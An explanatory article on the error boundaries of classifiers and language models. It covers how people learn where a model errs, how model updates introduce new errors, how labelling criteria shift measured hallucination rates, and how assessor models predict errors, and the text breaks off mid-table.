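# Error boundaries of classifiers: how to characterise and predict where a model is correct

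## What is an error boundary?

The error boundary of a classifier is the function that marks, for each input, whether the classifier's output is correct. A classifier is a model h that assigns each input x one label h(x) from a fixed set. A spam filter labels each message "spam" or "not spam", and a hospital's model might label each discharged patient "will return within 30 days" or "will not". Each input also has a true label, which records what the message really was or whether the patient did return within 30 days. The output is correct when it matches the true label. The error boundary shows which inputs the classifier labels correctly, while accuracy, the usual summary of a classifier's quality, gives only their share of all inputs.

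The name and the formal definition come from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They studied settings in which a model recommends and a person decides. Their running case is a doctor who takes a classifier's advice on whether to place a patient in a special, costly outpatient programme, and who can accept or override that advice each time. They define the error boundary as

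f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F},

where T means that h(x) is the correct action for x. For an ordinary classifier the second argument is redundant, since x already fixes h(x). It matters for a language model that samples its answers, because the same question can get a right answer on one occasion and a wrong one on the next.

The doctor has beliefs about when the advice is good. Bansal and colleagues call these beliefs a mental model and write it as m: x′ → {T, F}, where T means that the user trusts the model to get that input right and F means that the user does not. They write x′ rather than x because the user may see different features from those the model uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed tablets, which is not in the electronic record, while the model may have more recent test results than the doctor. Where m and f differ, the user either accepts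 a wrong output or overrides a right one.

A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), gives an example of how such a difference can arise. A doctor works for a year with a model that is 95% accurate and learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes errors on elderly patients. Although accuracy has gone up, the doctor's mental model of where the classifier errs is now wrong, because an error boundary is specific to one version of a model.

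### Decision boundary and error boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that the classifier labels differently. It is easy to confuse with the error boundary, but an invented example shows the difference. Each patient has two features, age (young or old) and blood pressure (low or high). The model uses only age, and predicts that every old patient will return to the hospital and no young patient will. In fact, the patients who return are the ones with low blood pressure.

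| Age | Blood pressure | Patients per 1,000 | Model's output | True label | Error boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Low | 100 | No return | Return | Incorrect |
| Young | High | 400 | No return | No return | Correct |
| Old | Low | 300 | Return | Return | Correct |
| Old | High | 200 | Return | No return | Incorrect |

The decision boundary separates young from old, but the errors fall on young people with low blood pressure and old people with high blood pressure, two groups that share neither feature. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) uses a third term, the task decision boundary, for the line between inputs whose true labels differ, which here separates low from high blood pressure. With two labels, the model errs exactly on the inputs that the two boundaries assign to different labels. For a perfect model, the two boundaries coincide and there are no errors.

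The model alone therefore does not determine the error boundary. If every old patient returned and no young patient did, this same model would make no errors, even though its decision boundary would be unchanged.

Anyone who knows a two-label classifier's outputs and its exact error boundary also knows every true label, because they can reverse the outputs marked "incorrect". Knowing every error therefore amounts to knowing how to do the task. With more than two labels, "incorrect" only rules out one of them. In practice, people look for something weaker, such as a short rule that catches most errors or a probability that an output is right.

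### Rules that describe errors

There is a trap in the notation of *Beyond Accuracy*. By the definition, f returns T where the model is correct. But when the authors write out an example, the formula describes where the model errs. For a model that gives wrong advice on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, they write f as

(age = old ∧ bloodPressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ bloodPressure = low),

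where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This happens to be the error rule for the table above. In their experiments, likewise, "small and circle" picks out the objects on which the model fails, and the companion paper uses "blue and square" in the same way. A user who took the formula by the letter of the definition would trust the model on precisely the patients it gets wrong. From here on, the error boundary returns "correct" or "incorrect", and a rule made of conditions always describes the error region, meaning the inputs on which the error boundary returns "incorrect".

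Parsimony is how simply one can state an error boundary. Bansal and colleagues work with rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", and measure complexity by the number of and-groups and the number of conditions in each. That rule has two groups of two conditions, so it is less parsimonious than "young and low blood pressure", which has one group of two. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a real error boundary can take any shape, but they chose this form because it let them vary complexity in controlled experiments on how users learn. Psychology offers some support for the choice. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman found that the length of the shortest logical formula for a category predicts well how hard the category is for people to learn.

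The word "shortest" matters because "old and high blood pressure, or old and low blood pressure" has four conditions but just means "old". The count also depends on the vocabulary. A doctor who uses the concept "blood pressure typical for the patient's age" can state the four-condition rule from the table as one condition. A longer rule doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since each condition added to an and-group makes the group smaller. For example, fewer patients are old, hypertensive and diabetic than are old and hypertensive.

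A related quantity, task dimensionality, is the number of features that describe each input. It determines how many candidate rules a user has to choose among. With two yes-or-no features, there are 4 possible rules that pair a condition on one feature with a condition on another. With three features there are 12, and with ten there are 180. Bansal and colleagues point out that extra features may make the model more accurate but its errors harder to learn.

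Even a short rule may fit the errors badly. Stochasticity is how far the best available rule fails to separate errors from correct outputs, and two numbers describe it:

P(error | rule holds) and P(error | rule does not hold).

A sharp boundary has the pair (1, 0) because the model always errs inside the rule and never outside it. (*Beyond Accuracy* lists the two numbers in the opposite order.) If a model errs on 90% of young patients with low blood pressure and on nobody else, the pair is (0.9, 0). These errors are one-sided, so a user can accept every output outside the rule without risk. With a pair such as (0.85, 0.15), one of the settings in the group's experiments, errors occur on both sides, so neither region is safe.

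Two models with the same accuracy can have different error rates inside and outside a rule. Suppose the rule covers 20% of inputs. A model with the pair (1, 0) errs on 20% of inputs, and so does a model with the pair (0.6, 0.1), since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. A user who overrides the model whenever the rule holds avoids every error in the first case. In the second, the same policy accepts wrong outputs on 8% of inputs and discards correct ones on another 8%.

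Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error boundary may be stochastic. The first is generalisation. Training often favours a simple model over one that fits every case, so the model gets some inputs near the decision boundary wrong. If the true dividing line is curved and the model draws a straight one, the errors lie in thin slivers between the two, and no short rule about age or blood pressure will pick them out cleanly. The second is a mismatch of features. Inputs that differ for the model look identical to the user, who sees it succeed on one and fail on the next for no apparent reason. The third is randomness in the outcome itself, which they attribute to missing features or a poor understanding of how features interact. This is similar to the mismatch of features, except that the model lacks the relevant information as well as the user.

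### From yes-or-no to a probability

The function f presupposes that the input settles the true label. Often it does not. Two patients with identical records go home on the same day, and one of them returns. No function of x and h(x) can mark both outputs properly, because the inputs and outputs are the same while the facts differ. A probability has to take the place of the yes-or-no answer:

η_h(x) = P(h(x) = Y | X = x).

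Here X is the input and Y its true label, both treated as random, and η_h(x) is the share of cases with input x on which the model's output is correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call η_h(x) the correctness posterior, though "correctness probability" is a plainer name. They define the ideal system that may decline to answer as one that accepts outputs in order from the highest η_h(x) to the lowest. Real systems have to use a confidence score instead, and calibration concerns whether such scores can be read as probabilities.

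Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that the true label is 1. The correctness probability η_h(x) is then η(x) where the model outputs 1, and 1 − η(x) where it outputs 0. If 70% of patients with a certain record return, the prediction "return" has a correctness probability of 0.7 and the prediction "no return" has 0.3. The best possible classifier always predicts the more likely label and is still wrong on 30% of these patients. Rabanser and Papernot call this unavoidable error Bayes noise. When the input determines the label, η_h(x) is always 0 or 1, and the original definition of the error boundary applies again.

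Hiding a feature has the same effect, even when nothing in the world is random. Suppose a user can see the age of the 1,000 patients in the table but not their blood pressure. The model is wrong on 100 of the 500 young patients, so its correctness probability for a young patient is 0.8. It is wrong on 200 of the 500 old patients, so its correctness probability for an old patient is 0.6. The best rule this user can state is "old", with the pair (0.4, 0.2). For a user who sees both features, the two-group rule has the pair (1, 0) with the same model and patients.

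In general, the correctness probability for a user who sees only x′ is the average of η_h(x) over all the full inputs x that look like x′, weighted by how common each one is:

P(correct | x′) = Σ P(x | x′) η_h(x).

For young patients, this average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The model is right more often than wrong in both age groups, so a user who knows only a patient's age should accept every output, including the 300 that are wrong. A user who also knows the patient's blood pressure can find and reverse all 300 errors.

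More records of the same kind would not help the first user. A million more patients with only their ages recorded would let the user estimate the figures 0.8 and 0.6 more precisely but would not change them. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that more data of the same sort cannot reduce this kind of uncertainty, but measuring additional features can. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate completely when a second is added. Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends on the features in use. Two doctors who know different things about the same patient can assign different probabilities that the same output is correct, and both can be right given what they know. An error boundary can therefore be called stochastic only relative to a particular observer.

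### Who decides what is correct?

So far we have assumed that the true label is known. This assumption is mostly harmless for a classifier. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that checking a classifier's correctness usually means comparing its most probable label with the one in the dataset. Free-text answers from a language model can't be checked this way, because a correct answer can take countless forms. A person or program has to judge each answer, and these judgments are then used as the error boundary.

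A program usually decides whether an answer is correct. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 of them (91%) used an automated judge of correctness. Of those 61, 14 checked the judge against human judgement. The judges range from exact matching and counts of shared words to language models that compare the answer with a reference answer. On common question-answering datasets, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that two popular families of word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, disagree substantially with each other and with a language-model judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared automated judges with human annotations of 450 samples and found that language-model judges agreed most closely with the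 annotators, while most scores based on shared words or on numerical representations of meaning did poorly.

Bad judgements of which answers are right add noise, and they can also change which confidence measure looks best. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven measures of a model's confidence by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure that ranked first by human judgement often ranked fourth to sixth under a poor automated judge.

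Some of this disagreement comes from weak judges, and some arises because "correct" has more than one meaning. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) examined this ambiguity in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They drew 300 questions from three public datasets, took an answer to each from three small open models, and had a human annotator label all 900 question–answer pairs as hallucinated or not. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 271. This gives a Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

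The study separates two criteria. Let a be the answer, c any claim in it, and R the reference answers in the dataset. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that R does not support:

y_faith = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c.

Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts R, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false:

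y_fact = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is verifiable and untrue.

The symbol ⊨ means "supports" and ⊭ means "does not support". A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, and the criteria differ only in such cases.

| Question and reference | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? Paris | Paris | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
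| Capital of France? Paris | Lyon | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Capital of France? Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| City on the River Yarra? Melbourne | Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

The criteria disagree only on the last row, but such cases are common because language models often elaborate. Valjakka and colleagues gave the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two short instructions that differed in the criterion. Switching instructions changed the labels on 29.6% of the 900 answers, and so changed where the error boundary lay. Agreement with the human annotator, who had applied factual correctness, rose from a κ of 0.41 to 0.71 when the judge used the same criterion.

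Using a more capable judge does not solve this problem. Under the faithfulness instruction, the larger GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human had passed. Under a factual-correctness instruction, it flagged 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 of the same answers under the first instruction and 24 under the second, apparently because it applied "not supported" more leniently from the start.

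To test whether elaboration was the cause, the researchers took 138 answers that both annotators had passed and cut each one down to its core. Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones, so elaboration accounts for more than half of the false alarms.

This matters for anyone who trains a second model to predict where the first one errs. If the labels come from a faithfulness judge, the second model may learn to predict that long answers are wrong. The labels are also least reliable on long answers. With the factual-correctness instruction, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and on 20–23% of answers cut off at the length limit.

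Even the human labels in this study do not quite mark an error boundary, because they record whether an answer is hallucinated rather than whether it is correct. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "I am not sure", the annotators' protocol counts the answer as not hallucinated because it makes no false claim, though nobody would call it correct. The same applies to a vague answer that avoids any checkable detail. Defining an error boundary for free text therefore requires deciding whether such answers count as correct, as errors, or as a third class, which f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F} does not allow.

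## Which error boundaries do people learn by using a model?

Users rarely get a written description of a model's error boundary, so they build a mental model of it by accepting or overriding outputs and seeing the results. Bansal and colleagues studied this process with an online game in which the researchers controlled the error boundary. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

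### A game in which only the error boundary pays

In the game, CAJA, the player decides whether each object on an assembly line is defective. The objects vary in shape, colour and size. An adviser named Marvin recommends an answer, and the player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button to get the right answer. The player sees the result and the payment immediately. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing.

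Marvin is right 80% of the time. A player who always accepts therefore earns, on average,

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object,

which is also what a player who always computes earns. The game generates the rule for which objects are defective at random, so players have no way to judge Marvin's answer on its merits. They can only make money by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong. If Marvin errs on small circles and on nothing else, a player who knows this computes for small circles, accepts the rest, and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

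With these payoffs, if Marvin is right about an object with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents on average, so a player should accept only when p is above 0.8. Accuracy is a poor guide to a model's value here. A player earns 1 cent per object with an adviser that is right 85% of the time but whose errors follow no pattern the player can find. That is less than a third of what a player earns with the 80% accurate adviser when they know its error boundary.

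Bansal and colleagues ran the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They hired 25 workers for each condition, at an average of $20 an hour, then excluded those who scored in the bottom quarter to remove people who had clicked without trying.

Over the rounds, the remaining workers' earnings came closer on average to those of a player who knows the error boundary. For most workers the gap shrank to zero, according to Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), which includes the 2019 studies.

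One worker's record over 100 rounds shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin erred on small circles, and the worker could see size, colour and shape. Early on, the worker accepted wrong advice on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began to override Marvin on small red circles. Soon the worker was overriding Marvin on red circles in general, which was too broad. The worker then accepted wrong advice on several small blue circles before learning to override on those too. After one more loss on a small red circle, the worker overrode Marvin on all small circles and made no further mistakes. Most of the wrong choices were in the first 45 rounds.

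A mental model can thus be wrong in two ways at once. Someone who believes that Marvin errs on red circles would override it on large red circles, where it is right, and accept its answer on small blue ones, where it is wrong. In this game, a needless override forgoes 4 cents and a wrong acceptance loses 16.

### Which boundaries were harder to learn

Bansal and colleagues compared boundaries by each worker's total earnings over the last 50 rounds. A worker who knew the boundary by then would earn about $1.60. Workers earned less when the error rule covered two combinations of features ("red and square, or small and circle") than when it covered one ("red and square"). They also generally earned less as the number of visible features rose from two to seven. Both results fit the idea that parsimonious boundaries in simple tasks are easier to learn.

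In a third result, however, scores were higher with less parsimonious rules. When the rule was a single group of conditions joined by "and" and the number of visible features was fixed, scores rose as the number of conditions increased from two to as many as six. The paper's explanation is that each added condition makes the errors more specific.

We can make this more exact by counting the kinds of object, as the player sees them, on which Marvin errs. If each of the d visible features has two possible values, a group of k conditions on those features, joined by "and", covers 2^(d−k) kinds.

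| Error rule | Visible features | Kinds of object with errors |
|---|---|---|
| One group of two conditions | 3 | 2 |
| One group of two conditions | 7 | 32 |
| One group of six conditions | 7 | 2 |
| Red and square, or small and circle | 3 | 4 |
| Red and square, or small and circle | 7 | 64 |

By this count, workers did better in all three results when fewer kinds of object had errors. The worker who was slow to learn about small circles had to learn about red ones and blue ones separately, then combine the two. If the rule had been "small and red and circle", learning about the red ones would have been enough. And if Marvin errs on one object in five whatever the rule, a longer rule makes the same few objects come up more often, so a worker can memorise them without finding the rule. This is an inference from the design, which the experiments did not test separately. If it is right, the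 benefit of longer rules may not carry over to a hospital, where no two patients look alike and a doctor has to generalise from a few cases.

All of those conditions had sharp boundaries. Bansal and colleagues then compared four pairs of error rates inside and outside the rule: (1, 0), (0.85, 0), (0.7, 0) and (0.85, 0.15). The share of workers who made the best choice rose over the rounds in the first three conditions. In the fourth, where the model made errors both inside and outside the rule, the share barely rose and stayed close to 50%.

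Noise on one side also did some harm. In the (0.7, 0) setting, Marvin was right on more rounds, but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Some of that distrust may have been sensible, because inside the rule Marvin is right only 30% of the time in this setting, far below the 80% at which accepting becomes worthwhile. Even a player who knew the rule perfectly would compute for those objects.

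The payoffs also make the result for two-sided errors harder to interpret. When Marvin errs on 15% of objects outside the rule, accepting those objects earns 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent each on average, compared with 4 cents when errors are one-sided. Even a player who follows the best policy loses 16 cents on about one accepted object in seven. Players in the two-sided setting therefore have weaker evidence about where the rule lies and a smaller reward for finding it, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

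*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a second paper that uses CAJA, reports the same tendencies. Scores fell with more visible features and with more noise, and they fell most with two-sided errors. Workers who had a wrong mental model, or who were unsure when Marvin erred, earned the least.

### What the game leaves out

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so the reported averages probably overstate how well people learn. A worker who clicks "accept" every time earns about nothing, but so does an honest worker who never finds the rule, and the cut removes both. If the researchers applied the cut to all conditions together, the hard conditions lost more workers than the easy ones, and the real differences between boundaries are larger than the reported ones. An average of only about 19 workers per condition remained, so small differences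 between conditions may be due to chance.

The researchers deliberately chose a task at which players had no skill, so that prior knowledge would not affect how they learned the boundary. Outside the game, a doctor can sometimes see that a recommendation is wrong for a particular patient without knowing where the model usually errs. But doctors get much worse feedback. It takes 30 days to learn whether a patient returns, and if the doctor has placed the patient in the special programme, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. CAJA players get a clear answer after every object and have at most seven features to consider. If they fail to learn a boundary, it would probably be at least as hard to learn from feedback in a clinic, and doctors might also fail to learn boundaries that players can.

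### When the model changes

A mental model that took 50 rounds to build can become wrong overnight if the developer replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues measure how far a new model h2 preserves the correct outputs of an old model h1 with a compatibility score:

C(h1, h2) = (inputs that both models get right) / (inputs that h1 gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The accuracies of the two models set a lower bound on the score. If the old model is right on a share a1 of inputs and the new one on a share a2, new errors can make up at most 1 − a2 of all inputs, so C is at least 1 − (1 − a2)/a1. For an update from 80% to 85% accuracy, this lower bound is about 0.81.

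Ordinary training takes no account of the old model. It minimises a loss L, which penalises the new model for its errors, whether or not the old model made the same ones. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance, for errors on inputs that the old model got right:

L_c = L(h2(x), y) + λ · 1[h1(x) = y] · L(h2(x), y).

Here y is the true label, and the term in square brackets equals 1 if the old model was right on x and 0 if it was wrong. λ sets how much extra weight a new error gets. With λ = 1, a new error counts twice as much as one the old model also made.

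To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an old model errs on 20 of every 100 objects, all of them small circles, and the developer has two candidates to replace it. Candidate A errs on 15 objects, none of them small circles. Candidate B errs on 16, of which 14 are small circles. For simplicity, let the loss be the number of errors. The last column applies the CAJA payoffs to a player who still computes for small circles and accepts everything else.

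| Model | Accuracy | New errors | C | Loss, λ = 0 | Loss, λ = 1 | Player's earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | – | – | 20 | 20 | 320 cents |
| Candidate A | 85% | 15 | 0.81 | 15 | 30 | 20 cents |
| Candidate B | 84% | 2 | 0.98 | 16 | 18 | 280 cents |

Ordinary training selects candidate A, and training with dissonance selects candidate B. Candidate A is the most accurate of the three models, but it eliminates almost all of the player's earnings. A newcomer who accepted everything from candidate A would make 100 cents, five times as much as the experienced player. An incompatible update therefore does the most harm to the users who understood the old model best.

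Bansal and colleagues tested an update of this size in CAJA. Workers played 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after round 75. Workers' scores improved when the new errors were compatible with the old error boundary and fell when they were not, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

To see whether real training produces incompatible updates, they trained successive classifiers on data about recidivism, credit risk and hospital mortality. Some compatibility scores were as low as 0.40, which means that the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. By the bound above, an update with so low a score must reduce accuracy if the old model was right on more than 62.5% of cases. Retraining with the dissonance penalty improved compatibility. The first improvements generally reduced predictive performance only a little, and further improvements reduced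 it more.

C is a limited measure of harm to users because it weights all formerly correct inputs equally, whether or not anyone had learned to rely on the model there. For example, fifteen new errors would break a rule that a user holds with confidence if they all fell on large red squares, but would make the boundary noisier if they were scattered over all objects. A user who had never trusted the model might not notice either change.

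### New errors in updated language models

Later papers use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips make up a fraction 1 − C of the inputs that the old model got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes them as most likely when a classifier gains new classes. The extra classes shrink the margins, which are the gaps between the right label's score and the other labels' scores, so a slight shift in the decision boundary can overturn even a confident, correct output.

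Researchers have proposed several remedies besides the dissonance penalty. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the old one's outputs, as well as ensembles, a fixed cap on the flip rate during training, and keeping the old model in service so that a system can choose between the two models' outputs case by case. *RAGFlip* (2026) also mentions blending the weights of the old and new models. Both papers extend the idea of an update. The first counts the correct answers that a model loses when it gains the option to abstain, and the second counts the queries whose results get worse when a developer replaces the search component that supplies a system with documents.

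Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips between successive versions of open language models. Both versions answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows some of their results, with C computed from the flip rate. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K and MATH contain school and competition mathematics, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

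| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Formerly right | Now wrong | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MBPP | +2.2 | 257 | 26 | 0.90 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 0.45 |

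In the first row, the new version corrects about 430 of the old version's errors but makes 365 new ones, for a net gain of 2.1 points on 3,000 questions. A user who relied on the old version for particular questions could easily find the new one worse.

Some flips reflect luck rather than the loss of a real ability, though. A model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and a later version may guess differently. This effect is largest where the old model is weak. On GPQA, a hard science test with four options, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and between 29% and 47% of previously right answers became wrong. The high compatibility on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 was already right on most problems, fits this explanation. All the models in the table have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the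 largest systems.

On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new version's answer was a good warning of new errors when Sheng and Lu looked only at questions that the old version had got right. The AUROC, here the probability that a lost answer ranks as riskier than a preserved one, was between 0.82 and 0.85. But a deployed system has no way to select only those questions. Over all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because low confidence also marks the many questions that both versions get wrong.

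Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In three trials with signals that compare the two versions, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips but lost some of the new version's correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly in one trial, did not change in another, and rose by 1.8 points in the third, or about three of the 164 programming problems in that test. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so the gain is weak evidence that the method would work on a new update.

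A language model's error boundary depends on the prompt as well as the version, so an update can raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human assessor's. They kept each prompt fixed and changed only the model. With a direct prompt, updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% on one test collection and from 60% to 39% on another. With a prompt that first has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions, the same update raised accuracy from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%.

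Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini under the direct prompt, and describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. That description conflicts with their accuracy figures. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points from 60% or less, so the newer model lost more than a third of those grades. The rate is consistent with a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. If the other rates are also shares of all grades, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost more than a quarter of the formerly correct grades, even though accuracy rose by 13 and 17 points on the two collections. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only about 5%.

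Some of these new errors followed recognisable patterns. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort the regressions within the Gemini Flash family by cause, and checked 50 of its decisions by hand. With the direct prompt, the newer model had given too much weight to a single keyword or requirement in 31% of cases. With the question-based prompt, it had dismissed marginally relevant passages as irrelevant in 33%. A user might learn to watch for such patterns, but neither this study nor Sheng and Lu's tested this by giving users the updated models.

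### Errors on easy tasks and on hard tasks

In CAJA, no object is harder than another, so players start without expectations about where Marvin will fail. People who use a language model, however, often expect it to fail on what they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when errors go against this expectation. The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex, depending on the group.

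Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under a standard procedure, the computer drew a random price and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so it was best to bid exactly what the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

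These bids varied only weakly with the error rate. If participants had expected the success rates they had seen to continue, and cared only about average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But they had to write their own prompts in the second phase, so a low bid could also reflect doubts about their skill.

The average bid also can't show whether people learned the error boundary. Someone who saw the tool fail on the five hardest diagrams and learned the pattern might bid close to 50 cents on easy diagrams and close to nothing on hard ones. Someone who saw the same failures but remembered only that the tool failed half the time would bid 25 cents on every diagram. Over an equal mix of easy and hard diagrams, their average bids would be about the same. The finding that people did not penalise errors on easy tasks therefore doesn't show whether they had a good mental model of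 the tool or none.

Prior beliefs may still play a part. In an exploratory analysis that needs confirmation, Anthis and colleagues found that, among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. They suggest that reliance depends partly on whether errors occur where users expect them and partly on how easily users can see the pattern. Both patterns in their study were easy to see because the errors were at one end of a scale of complexity. They expect that errors tied to an inconspicuous feature, such as an unusual character in a label, would discourage users more than errors on easy tasks do, but they have not tested this.

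## How well can a second model predict where the first one errs?

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an online challenge in which people forecast whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly and did only marginally better than chance. A second model may do better, because it can learn from thousands of marked outputs, whereas a CAJA player saw about a hundred. Researchers call a model trained to make such predictions an assessor.

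### Training an assessor

The recipe has four steps.

1. Run the model on labelled cases that played no part in its training.
2. Compare each output with the true label, and mark it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Train an assessor on some of these cases to predict the mark. Its prediction is an estimate of the correctness probability.
4. Test the assessor on the remaining cases.

For the hospital model that uses only age, an assessor given each patient's age and blood pressure can learn the exact error boundary. An assessor given only age can at best predict the model's success rate in each age group.

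The first step excludes training cases because a model's record on them is a poor guide to its errors elsewhere. A flexible classifier can fit its training cases almost perfectly, including the odd ones. Suppose a model is right on 99.9% of its 10,000 training cases and on 85% of new ones. The training cases would supply ten errors, some of which might be mislabelled records, while 10,000 new cases would supply 1,500. An assessor trained on the model's results for the training cases would predict success nearly everywhere. Training cases are harder to exclude with language models, because their training data may include questions from public tests.

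An assessor can memorise its own training cases in the same way, so the fourth step uses fresh ones. Anyone who compares several assessors also needs a third batch of cases for choosing between them, because the best score on any one batch is probably partly due to luck.

This method needs more labelled cases as models improve, because errors become rarer. A model that is 85% accurate makes 150 errors on a thousand cases, while one that is 99% accurate makes only 10. An error boundary is also specific to one version of a model, so each update requires marking the model's answers again. One way to spread this work across models is to give the assessor a description of the model as well as the case, so that a single assessor can learn from the records of many models. *Beyond the high score* (2025) sets out this approach in a general form.

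A second model, called an assessor, can separate outputs that are right 95% of the time from outputs that are right 60% of the time. A doctor might then accept the safer ones and check the rest. With two labels, reversing the outputs would not improve either group, because it helps only when an output is more likely wrong than right. A model that already makes good use of its inputs should produce few such outputs. For a language model, predicting an error can be much easier than supplying the right answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention earlier work in which small language models predicted larger ones' success on certain tasks well enough to almost halve the errors.

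### With or without the output

Some assessors get only the input, while others also get the model's output. Pacchiardi and colleagues call an assessor that relies on the output a "verifier". For an ordinary classifier, the output adds no information in principle, but with it the assessor does not have to predict what the model will do.

The difference between a verifier that sees the model's answer and an assessor that sees only the input is larger for a language model. A verifier given an equation and the answer "x = 3" can check the answer by substituting 3 into the equation. An input-only assessor has to assign the same probability of being correct to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If the model samples its answers, the assessor can at best estimate how often the model gets that question right.

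Input-only assessors can send a question to a person or another model before the first model runs, and a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead them. For these reasons, PredictaBoard, a benchmark for assessors, doesn't let them use outputs. It does let them use a language model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that activations can predict whether the model will succeed before it writes a word. Asking the model whether it will succeed is less dependable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many coding tasks it would solve.

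### Scoring an assessor

The usual measure of an assessor is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. Suppose a model answers ten questions, seven correctly, and two assessors score the answers. The table lists each assessor's scores from highest to lowest, with ✓ for correct answers and ✗ for incorrect ones.

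| Assessor | Answers, highest score first | AUROC | Kept at 20% tolerance | Kept at 10% tolerance |
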